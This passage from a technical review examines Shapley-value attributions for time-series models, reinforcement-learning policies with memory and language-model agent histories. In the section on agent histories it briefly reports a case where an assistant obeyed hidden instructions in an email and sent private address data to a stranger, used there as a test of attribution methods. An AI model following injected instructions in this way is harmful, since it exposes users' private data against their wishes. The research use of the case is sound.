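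With time windows as players, a learned conditional model scored between 0.10 and 0.16 (lower is better) on the three datasets without periodic movement, while independent replacement from stored sequences, judged against its own correct answer, scored between 0.28 and 0.41. On two datasets that imitate the rhythm of walking, the learned model did worse, scoring 0.76 and 0.87 compared with 0.21 and 0.16 for independent replacement. Papillon and colleagues explain that the windows of a periodic movement all contain the same information, so their attributions are uniform. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure with the exact conditional distribution scored 0.22 on both datasets. The learned model seems to have failed to capture the rhythm. It did far better with joints as players (0.19 and 0.22), a setup closer to what an attribution trace for the swimmer would need.

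The benchmark also shows that a method can easily look inaccurate when it is scored against the answer to a different question. On one dataset, replacing missing features with zero, the average in these data, gave an error of 0.00 against the correct answer for independent replacement and 0.25 against the correct answer for conditional replacement.

Papillon and colleagues average the replacement values before running the model once, whereas KernelSHAP averages the model's outputs. For the swinging joint at $x = 0$, the velocity is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average is 0. But the joint is never motionless at the centre of its swing, so their method runs the model on an impossible state.

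People may not notice when an attribution relies on impossible combinations of feature values. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, analysts rated one variant the clearest even though it draws each missing feature's value separately, which makes it especially prone to such combinations.

### Replacing features according to cause and effect

A robot's mechanics offer another way to fill in missing values. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) explains a policy that uses a robot arm to move a lever to a target angle. The policy receives eight observations: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It controls the three joints and the gripper. The distances depend on the joint angles, so KernelSHAP's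 composite observations can pair a posture with distances that are impossible in that posture.

Causal SHAP, which Tom Heskes and three colleagues introduced in 2020, treats the known features as if someone had set them in the physical world:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C)\bigr].$$

Bending a joint changes the distance to the lever, so the method draws distances that fit the known joint angles. The analyst has to supply the order of causes. Remman and colleagues put the target first, then the joint angles, then the gripper and the distances, and the lever's current angle last. (Chen and colleagues use the word "interventional" for independent replacement because they have in mind a change to the model's input, which leaves the other inputs alone.)

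They compared the two methods at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Causal SHAP generally attributed more to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP attributed more to the distances. During the pull, the two distances made up over half of the total size of KernelSHAP's attributions for three of the four actions. The target angle is not causally connected to the other features, so its attributions should be similar under both methods, and they were.

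Remman and colleagues find the causal results more intuitive, because it is hard to control a joint without knowing where it is. The causal result for the grasp is less intuitive, because Causal SHAP gave the lever's angle the lowest attributions overall when the gripper closed on the lever, whereas KernelSHAP gave it the highest. Remman and colleagues call this causal result curious and suspect that the credit went to features earlier in the causal order. The software also required them to assume that the joints affect the gripper. They did not alter any observation to see how the arm would respond, so the comparison shows that the replacement matters but not which method is right. Depending on the method, an analyst who plotted traces through the grasp and the pull, which belong to the same episode, could conclude that the policy was guided mainly by distances or mainly by joint angles.

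### How much background data is enough

Engelhardt and colleagues tested a more practical choice, the number of stored observations. For each of six tasks, they recorded ten episodes of the trained agent, which gave 10,000 observations (about 1,700 for Lunar Lander). They reduced these to background sets of between 1 and 1,000 points, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar observations and keeps the average of each group. They computed SHAP values for the same 1,000 observations with each background set, repeated each run five times, and measured the error relative to the values from 1,000 background points.

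They fitted a curve to the errors in each task as a function of $N$, the number of background points. The last two columns give the errors these curves imply for $N = 5$. All errors are in standard deviations of the action.

| Task | Sampling | Clustering | Five sampled points | Five cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | $0.53\,N^{-0.53}$ | $0.54\,N^{-0.83}$ | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Swimmer | $0.38\,N^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\,N^{-0.97}$ | 0.14 | 0.05 |
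| Hopper | $0.50\,N^{-0.51}$ | $0.38\,N^{-0.71}$ | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Walker2d | $0.42\,N^{-0.47}$ | $0.36\,N^{-0.64}$ | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | $0.23\,N^{-0.49}$ | $0.15\,N^{-0.57}$ | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Ant | $0.23\,N^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\,N^{-0.43}$ | 0.11 | 0.06 |

With random sampling, the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, like the error of any average of independent draws. Clustering gave smaller errors in every task, and the error usually fell faster, though not for Ant. Clustering added only seconds or minutes to a calculation that could take hours. Engelhardt and colleagues consider about five points enough, because the error is then well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. This standard is reasonable for large attributions, but a small one could still have the wrong sign.

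A small background set distorts the shape of a trace less than one might expect from these errors. If the policy is linear and the analyst uses the same set at every step, a poor estimate of a feature's average shifts its whole trace up or down by the same amount, without changing the size of any jump.

The experiment measures only sampling error within one source of data, because every background point came from the trained agent's own episodes. The swimmer's forward speed averages about 0.35 metres per second, so if the background data came from a swimmer at rest, a linear policy's attribution for forward velocity would be higher at every step by about 0.35 times the velocity's weight. Collecting more data from either source would not remove the difference. Remman and colleagues took their background data from recorded episodes of their robot, leaving out those that contained the moments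 they wanted to explain, while Liessner and colleagues took theirs from the same drive they explained.

The two sources set different standards of comparison, and neither is wrong. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) present *GRAIL*, a method for explaining models of heart recordings and other signals. By default, they fill in missing values from normal cases, so each attribution measures a departure from normal. Using other sources hardly changed the faithfulness of their explanations, and they conclude that choosing a source is a decision about what the explanation means.

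### When the background moves

If the background data change during an episode, the base value needs a time index as well. Subtracting the completeness equation for step $t$ from the one for step $t'$ then gives

$$a(t') - a(t) = \bigl[\phi_0(t') - \phi_0(t)\bigr] + \sum_{j} \bigl[\phi_j(t') - \phi_j(t)\bigr].$$

If the base value changes but the action stays the same, the sum of the attributions must change by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, the linear policy $a = 0.8v + 0.2\theta$ outputs a torque of 0.9 when $v = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$. If the average of $v$ in the background data rises from 0 to 0.5, the base value rises from 0 to 0.4 and the attribution of $v$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the policy, its input and its output are unchanged.

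This can happen when an analyst uses the most recent observations as the background. Suppose the torque equals the position of the swinging joint, and the background at each step is the last quarter of a cycle. The base value then swings too, with 90% of the torque's amplitude and a delay of 45°. The attribution is the torque minus this base value, which is a wave with 73% of the torque's amplitude that runs 60° ahead of it. For a movement with the swimmer's rhythm, the trace would peak about six steps before the torque, and an analyst might think the policy anticipates the movement. A window of exactly one cycle would avoid this, because its average stays constant.

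By design, the background data often changes during training. Beechey and Şimşek replace missing features with values from the states that the current policy visits, and those states change as the agent learns. An attribution can then change because of the new policy or because of the new states. To separate the two effects, an analyst can compute attributions for the old and new policies with each set of background data. Within an episode, the analyst only needs to use the same background set throughout and plot the base value with the attribution traces.

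### Noise or a steep policy

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, explained the decisions of a small wheeled robot that navigates with a laser scanner. The SHAP values of the laser readings varied strongly with minor changes in the input. To make the display easier to read, they clustered neighbouring laser points and coloured each group by its average SHAP value. The robot often turned right when an obstacle was on its left, as a person would expect, but it also used information that made no sense to Remman and Lekkas. They suspect that the policy had overfitted to one map, and leave the cause of the variability to later work.

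Averaging over a group reduces random error, but it also hides real differences between the points in it. It therefore doesn't show whether the variability came from the estimate or from the policy. Repeated runs can:

1. Explain one observation twice with the same random seed and the same background data. The results should be identical. If they are not, something else in the policy or the software is random.
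2. Keep the background data and change the seed. The spread of the results is the error from sampling coalitions.
3. Keep the seed and draw a new background set from the same source. The spread is now the error from sampling the background.
4. To compare two steps, use the same seed and background data for both, and repeat the pair with many seeds. A difference that persists is not sampling noise.

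Suppose a feature's attribution is 0.30 at one step and 0.18 at the next, and each estimate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two separate runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a drop of 0.12 could be noise. Paired runs use the same coalitions and replacements at both steps, so much of the error cancels. If the paired runs all give drops between 0.10 and 0.14, the drop is not noise. GRAIL applies the same principle within a single explanation by reusing the random draws when it adds a feature.

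Sampling noise can be substantial. In one of Menadjiev and colleagues' synthetic examples, using 128 random orders of the players gave an error of about 14% of the average attribution, although the ranking of the regions was already almost stable. When Papillon and colleagues recomputed attributions for 68 players with a new sample of coalitions, the correlation between the two sets of attributions was about 0.88 with 8,192 coalitions and 0.97 with 32,768.

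For a policy without interactions between features, however, KernelSHAP has no coalition noise. The output for each coalition is an exact sum of the features' separate effects, and the regression recovers those effects from any sample large enough to determine the coefficients. A large spread in the second test is therefore a sign of interactions. For the swimmer, an analyst can avoid the noise by computing all 256 coalitions, which takes 1,280 runs of the policy per step with five background points.

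Even an exact attribution can change sharply while the action barely moves. For the policy with cancelling terms, if the torque rises by 0.01, independent replacement raises the position's attribution by 0.11 and lowers the velocity's by 0.10. Under conditional replacement, each attribution rises by 0.005. The policy is steep, but only in directions the joint never takes. Something similar might explain the laser robot's unstable SHAP values, since neighbouring laser readings are closely related and replacing some of them independently gives a jagged scan. Making small, realistic changes to the whole scan and recording the action would show whether that policy is also steep in situations the robot meets.

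### The same problem in tests of attributions

Tests that remove the highest-ranked inputs need replacement values too. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues scored the same set of attributions from their method SWING with three kinds of replacement. They also used a generative model of the patient data to measure how far the altered inputs departed from expected values.

| Replacement | CPD | Out-of-distribution score |
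|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Last recorded value | 12.98 | 0.093 |

The model and attributions were the same in every row, but replacing missing features with zeros gave a faithfulness score more than twice as high as replacing them with the last recorded value. Much of the higher score probably comes from the model reacting to strange inputs. The last recorded value suits hourly medical data, but a swimmer's observations barely change in 0.04 seconds. Using it there would hardly disturb the swimmer's policy, so the test would have little power.

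The choice of replacement can also reverse a ranking of attribution methods. Menadjiev and colleagues scored each method twice, once with realistic replacements from a generative model and once with cruder ones. Each score is the correlation between the method's attributions and the explained model's response when features are removed, so higher is better.

| Method | Synthetic signals, realistic | Synthetic signals, crude | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, crude |
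|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |

On the synthetic signals, each method does well when the test removes inputs in roughly the way the method does, so Menadjiev and colleagues report both scores. They overstate the results on real data when they say that GRAIL still scores best under its competitors' kind of replacement, since it scores below both other methods on heartbeats.

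Two tests can disagree about which replacement is best, even when both use the attribution method's own replacement. Papillon and colleagues explained two models that judge the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's walk. Filling in values from other patients' recordings gave the best correlation between attributions and changes in the output (0.96 and 0.95), but filling in averages did best when they removed the highest-ranked time windows one after another.

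Blinding has the same weakness. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid a joint angle from the swimmer's policy, the policy received a constant angle together with a changing angular velocity. Part of the lost return may come from this contradiction rather than from the missing information. Repeating the experiment with the hidden angle predicted from the other observations would show how large that part is.

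## How to attribute decisions of policies with memory

Replacement values determine what a policy receives at the current step. A policy with memory also acts on earlier observations, so an analyst has to decide how to treat those too.

An agent needs memory when a single observation leaves out something that matters for the next action. The swimmer observes its angular velocities and can manage without one. If it saw only the angles, it would have to compare successive observations to know which way a joint was swinging. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes two common solutions. The simpler one feeds the last few observations to the policy together. The other is a recurrent network, which keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a set of numbers that it updates at every step:

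$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t).$$

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) treats the hidden state as an approximate belief about the true state of the environment, which the observations only partly reveal.

A policy with a hidden state can take different actions after the same observation. Suppose a policy has one feature that averages zero, starts with $h_0 = 0$, updates its hidden state by $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ and outputs $h_t$ as the torque. The table compares two episodes that differ only in their first observation.

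| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Observations at steps 1 and 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.8, 0.2 |
| Hidden state after step 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Torque at step 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Attribution of the current observation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Base value with the hidden state fixed | 0.4 | −0.4 |

At step 2, the observation and its attribution are the same in both episodes, but the torques have opposite signs. The difference comes entirely from the base value, which an attribution trace doesn't show. Resetting the hidden state to zero before computing the attributions would be worse, because the policy would then output 0.2 in both episodes, and the agent didn't apply that torque in either.

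Memory can also reverse the sign of a current input's attribution. Suppose the torque at step 2 is the product of a cue seen at step 1 and a signal seen at step 2, both of which average zero. If we hold the hidden state fixed and the signal is 1, the signal's attribution is 1 after a cue of 1 and −1 after a cue of −1. The policy does respond to the signal in opposite ways in these two cases, but the current inputs alone don't explain why, because the response depends on the earlier cue.

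### When the agent decides and when the information arrived

Attributions for a policy with memory need two time indices. We write $\phi_j(s,t)$ for the attribution of feature $j$, observed at step $s$, to the decision at step $t$. If the first policy above observes 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, its attributions form a triangular grid.

| Decision | Input from step 1 | Input from step 2 | Input from step 3 | Torque |
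|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.8 |
| Step 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 |
| Step 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

A row explains one decision, and a column follows one observation through the decisions it affects. An ordinary attribution trace plots only the diagonal (0.8, 0.2, −0.4), so it omits the effects of remembered observations. Kim and colleagues compare two rows to split a change into new, delayed and removed inputs. For a swimmer with memory, a full episode would produce just over eight million attributions instead of 16,000.

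When current and remembered inputs interact, the diagonal also depends on how the analyst treats the hidden state. In the example with the cue, the signal gets an attribution of 1 if the hidden state is fixed, but the signal and the cue each get 0.5 if the cue is also a player.

The grid covers only influence that passes through memory. An early observation also affects later decisions through the environment, because it changes the agent's action and therefore what the agent sees next. Replacing the observation from step 1 while keeping the recorded observation from step 2 leaves out this second route. Measuring both routes requires a closed-loop test.

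It might seem safe to plot only the diagonal when the current observation contains everything the agent needs. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, found otherwise. They built ten simple video games, each with one version that shows the full state and another that hides part of it, and trained agents with seven kinds of memory. They then measured how sensitive the agent's Q-values at step $n$ were to each earlier observation $o_t$, as a share of the total:

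$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(h_n,a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(h_n,a) \rVert_1} .$$

In the fully visible games, the last observation is enough, so it could have had all of the sensitivity, but the sensitivity was spread across the whole episode for every type of memory and every game. Wang and colleagues also showed that unusual observations can contaminate the memory and disturb the policy much later. Each observation's share of the sensitivity doesn't show how much old observations matter in absolute terms, or whether they change the agent's choice. But an analyst can't assume that a policy ignores its memory just because the task doesn't require one.

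### TimeSHAP: explaining one decision from the whole history

In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted KernelSHAP to recurrent networks to explain why a network had flagged a bank transaction as possible fraud. They considered three ways to treat the hidden state. Fixing it explains only the current event, and treating it as one extra feature gives the entire past a single attribution. They chose instead to replace parts of the recorded history and run the network again from the start.

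The history is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each event. TimeSHAP can use three kinds of players:

- events, where a missing player means replacing a whole column with average values;
- features, where it means replacing a whole row;
- cells, where it means replacing one feature of one event.

Half the histories had more than 138 events, far too many for an exact calculation, so TimeSHAP groups the older events. It splits the history into an older and a newer block and calculates their two Shapley values, which takes only four coalitions. It starts with only the latest event in the newer block and moves the boundary back one event at a time until the older block's attribution is below a threshold, such as 0.025. Treating the older block as a single player reduced the median number of players from 138.5 to 14. But the grouping could hide important events whose attributions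 cancel out, because the block's total attribution would still be below the threshold.

Attributing a decision to individual cells, each holding the value of one feature at one event, requires more grouping. TimeSHAP first finds the events and features with large attributions, then keeps the cells where they cross as separate players and merges the rest. In Bento and colleagues' illustration, grouping reduces a table of 60 events and 10 features from 600 cells to 13 players.

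On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score and earlier events for 59%. In one history of 286 events, the flagged transaction had an attribution of only 0.001. The largest attributions were 0.48 for a change to the account's settings four steps earlier and 0.24 for the transaction just before the flagged one. The settings change, followed by a login and a transaction, matches a known pattern in stolen accounts, which an explanation based only on the current event could not have found.

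The estimates varied widely over ten repeated runs. The standard deviation of the attributions was 0.98 times their average with the chosen grouping and 1.71 times without any grouping. Small attributions raise this ratio, but it is still a reason not to read much into modest differences between events.

Applying TimeSHAP to one prediction fills one row of the grid. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) fills the remaining rows by applying it to every prediction during a patient's stay in intensive care, each time using all the steps up to that prediction.

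### Time-consistent Shapley values

If every cell is a separate player, one feature at ten steps counts as ten players. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) instead keeps each feature as one player and spreads its attribution over time. The idea comes from economists who study long-term agreements. Suppose several firms agree to cooperate for years and promise each a share of the total profit. At any time, the payments a firm has received plus its fair share of the remaining profit should equal the original promise, so that no firm wants to renegotiate.

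For a model, $\phi(0,i)$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$ over the whole history. The remaining share $\phi(t,i)$ is its Shapley value when the first $t$ steps are known and only the later ones can be missing. The payments $\beta$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{w=0}^{t-1} \beta(w,i) + \phi(t,i) = \phi(0,i)$$

at every step, and it follows that

$$\beta(t,i) = \phi(t,i) - \phi(t+1,i) .$$

A feature's attribution at each step is the amount by which its remaining share falls. With $N$ features and $W$ steps, the calculation involves $W \cdot 2^N$ coalitions instead of $2^{WN}$. For eight features over ten steps, that is 2,560 coalitions instead of about $10^{24}$.

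But the attributions don't necessarily show when useful information arrived. In the example with the cue, suppose the cue and the signal each equal 1 at the step where they appear and 0 at the other step.

| | Cue | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole history | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Remaining share after step 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment for step 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Payment for step 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

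The signal receives −0.5 for step 1, although it was at its average then and had no effect. Once the cue is known, the value of the upcoming signal rises from 0.5 to 1, and the −0.5 offsets this rise in advance. With cells as players, the signal would get 0 for step 1 and 0.5 for step 2, which better reflects when it mattered.

Villani and colleagues compared the two approaches on a recurrent network that read ten steps of a household's electricity use. The results differed greatly, and the time-consistent values had larger and more sudden spikes. The researchers did not test which values were more faithful, and they left the study of the method's properties for later work.

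They also proposed summing each column of the grid, which gives an observation's total attribution over all the predictions it affects. In the three-step example above, the first observation would score 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4 and the last −0.4. In the household data, peaks in these sums linked most jumps in electricity use to one group of appliances. Effects of opposite sign cancel in the sum, so the full column is more informative than its total.

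### TempShap: every cell as a player

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) returns to individual cells, without grouping them. Its models forecast the next 24 values of a series, such as temperature, from the last 24 steps of up to 14 features. The payoff is the forecast's negative squared error, calculated separately for each future value, so a positive attribution means the cell made the forecast more accurate.

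TempShap begins with every cell at its average and restores the cells one at a time in random order, recording how the payoff changes. It then repeats the process in reverse order and averages the two results. Further pairs of orders make the estimates more precise. Zhao and colleagues prove three guarantees:

- The estimates are unbiased, so they equal the Shapley values on average over random orders.
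- They satisfy completeness, even with a single pair of orders.
- For a linear forecaster (including one with a constant term), a single order and its reverse give the exact values.

The last guarantee holds because a linear model's squared error contains only effects of single cells and of pairs of cells. Averaging the results from one order and its reverse splits each pair's joint effect equally, as the Shapley value requires. With 336 cells, an exact calculation takes two passes of 337 model runs instead of $2^{336}$ runs.

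In one test, Zhao and colleagues generated data in which one feature mattered only at positions 8 to 11 of the input window and another only at positions 16 to 19. The true centres of these periods were 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap estimated them as 9.7 and 17.0. Methods that treated whole features or blocks of time as players could not separate the two periods.

A second test used two nearly identical features, whose joint value is the accuracy lost by masking both. TempShap gave the pair 104% of this value, while the scores from masking one cell at a time added up to only 50%. Squared error would explain the 50% if the model averages the two copies. Masking one then halves the prediction, which loses only a quarter as much accuracy as masking both, so the two scores add up to half the joint value. When Zhao and colleagues used whole features as players, the pair's exact Shapley values added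 up to 347% of its joint value. Adding up cell attributions therefore doesn't generally give the feature's attribution, and the same caution applies to TimeSHAP's three kinds of explanation.

On real data, TempShap's advantage over the one-at-a-time ranking depended on what replaced the removed cells. Zhao and colleagues removed the highest-ranked cells first and measured the loss of accuracy in 27 runs, covering three datasets, three types of model and three training runs of each. TempShap's ranking beat the other in 26 runs when they replaced the removed cells with averages, as TempShap does, but in only 11 when they used values predicted from the remaining cells.

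In this form, TempShap can't explain a policy, because its payoff is the error, which can't be calculated without the correct answer. An analyst could use the torque as the payoff instead. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the error with the forecast itself, the average position of the important inputs moved by at most 0.3 steps. TempShap's second time axis also differs from the grid's. All 24 forecast values come from the same input window, whereas a policy receives a new observation before each decision.

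### Histories of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model also acts on a long history, which consists of user requests, results from tools, stored notes and its own earlier messages. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score each part of the history by how much it raises the likelihood of the final action. If $C_{\le i}$ is the history up to part $i$ and $a$ is the action, the score is

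$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i-1}) .$$

They then look for the most influential sentences within the highest-scoring parts. In one case, a user asked an assistant to read an email that contained hidden instructions to send private address data to a stranger, and the assistant followed those instructions. The email had the highest score, and the first sentence of the hidden instructions ranked highest within it.

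Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight histories generated by Llama-3.1-70B. In 93.75% of cases, its top-ranked sentence was one that all five annotators had marked as a likely cause, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. This measures agreement with people's judgement of the cause, which may differ from what the model responded to. It also evaluates only the choice of sentences, not the scores $g_i$.

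The scores $g_i$ add up to the total rise in log-likelihood after the first part, but they depend on the order in which the parts appear. Each score is a part's marginal contribution in chronological order, whereas a Shapley value averages marginal contributions over all orders. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.1 without either of two messages and 0.8 with both, so the total gain is $\log 8 = 2.08$. The table shows the scores of the first and second message when either is enough by itself and when the agent needs both.

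| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological score $g_i$ | 2.08 and 0 | 0 and 2.08 |
| Removing one message | 0 and 0 | 2.08 and 2.08 |
| Shapley value | 1.04 and 1.04 | 1.04 and 1.04 |

Swapping the messages would swap the chronological scores, although the agent's final action depends on both messages equally. The scores are useful for finding when an action became likely, which is a different question from how much the action depends on each message. (Time-consistent payments have a similar property. At each step, they sum to the change in the output when that step is revealed in chronological order.)

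Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the first two methods on a much larger scale in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected 1,351 agent histories, each labelled with one main cause, and scored 1,349 of them. The table shows how often each method ranked that cause first.

| Behaviour explained | Histories | Chronological score | Removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
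| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The chronological score may favour early parts, because the first messages make almost any relevant reply much more likely. This would help when the user's original request caused the decision, but would hurt when the cause was something the agent found later. Removing one part has the opposite weakness, since it can overlook an early request that later messages repeat.

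Distant causes were harder to find. Removing one part identified the cause of an unsafe action 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% when it came earlier. The labels are uncertain, because a language model helped to produce them and, as Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge, some histories have other plausible explanations. Labeling a single main cause also can't represent cases where either of two messages would have been enough to cause the action. Neither method compared used Shapley values, so the benchmark doesn't show whether averaging over orders would do better.

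### Gradients and attention

*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison of methods. It tested ten ways to explain the predictions that recommendation systems make from a user's past choices. One task was to predict from a user's last 100 or 1,000 videos whether they would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds. The other was to predict a user's next film from their last 200.

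One test of faithfulness used two trained copies of each model. The first supplied the attributions. The second was trained with a random 5% of the history hidden, so that it could handle missing history. Each user's past choices were ranked by attribution and hidden from the second copy in groups of about 5%, and its predicted probability was recorded. If the attributions are faithful, hiding the groups with the highest attributions should lower the probability most, so the correlation between attribution and predicted probability should be near −1.

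| Method and model | 100 videos | 1,000 videos | 200 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, convolutional network | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| GradientSHAP, convolutional network | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| KernelSHAP, convolutional network | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| Raw attention, standard Transformer | 0.930 | 0.178 | −0.951 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, standard Transformer | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
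| Gradient-weighted attention, SASRec | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods, particularly Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, are the most faithful. Raw attention weights, which show how strongly a Transformer draws on each past item, were unreliable. For the standard Transformer, they ranked past items almost perfectly for films but almost exactly backwards for 100 videos. Multiplying the weights by gradients helped in most cases.

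The case against raw attention is stronger than the case for gradients over Shapley values. Pandey and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP only to the convolutional network, where KernelSHAP also did well, and tested the attention methods only on Transformers, so differences between the two groups may reflect the model as well as the method. The gradient scores also had no sign, because they reduced each past choice's attributions to a single length. They used the second copy of the model to measure the effect of hiding the choices, so the test is valid only if both copies rely on the same parts of the history.

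The length of the history can't alone explain the weak result of −0.308, because the same method scored −0.983 with 1,000 videos on SASRec, a Transformer designed for recommendation. The paper explains the weak result by length because attention tends to spread more evenly over many items.
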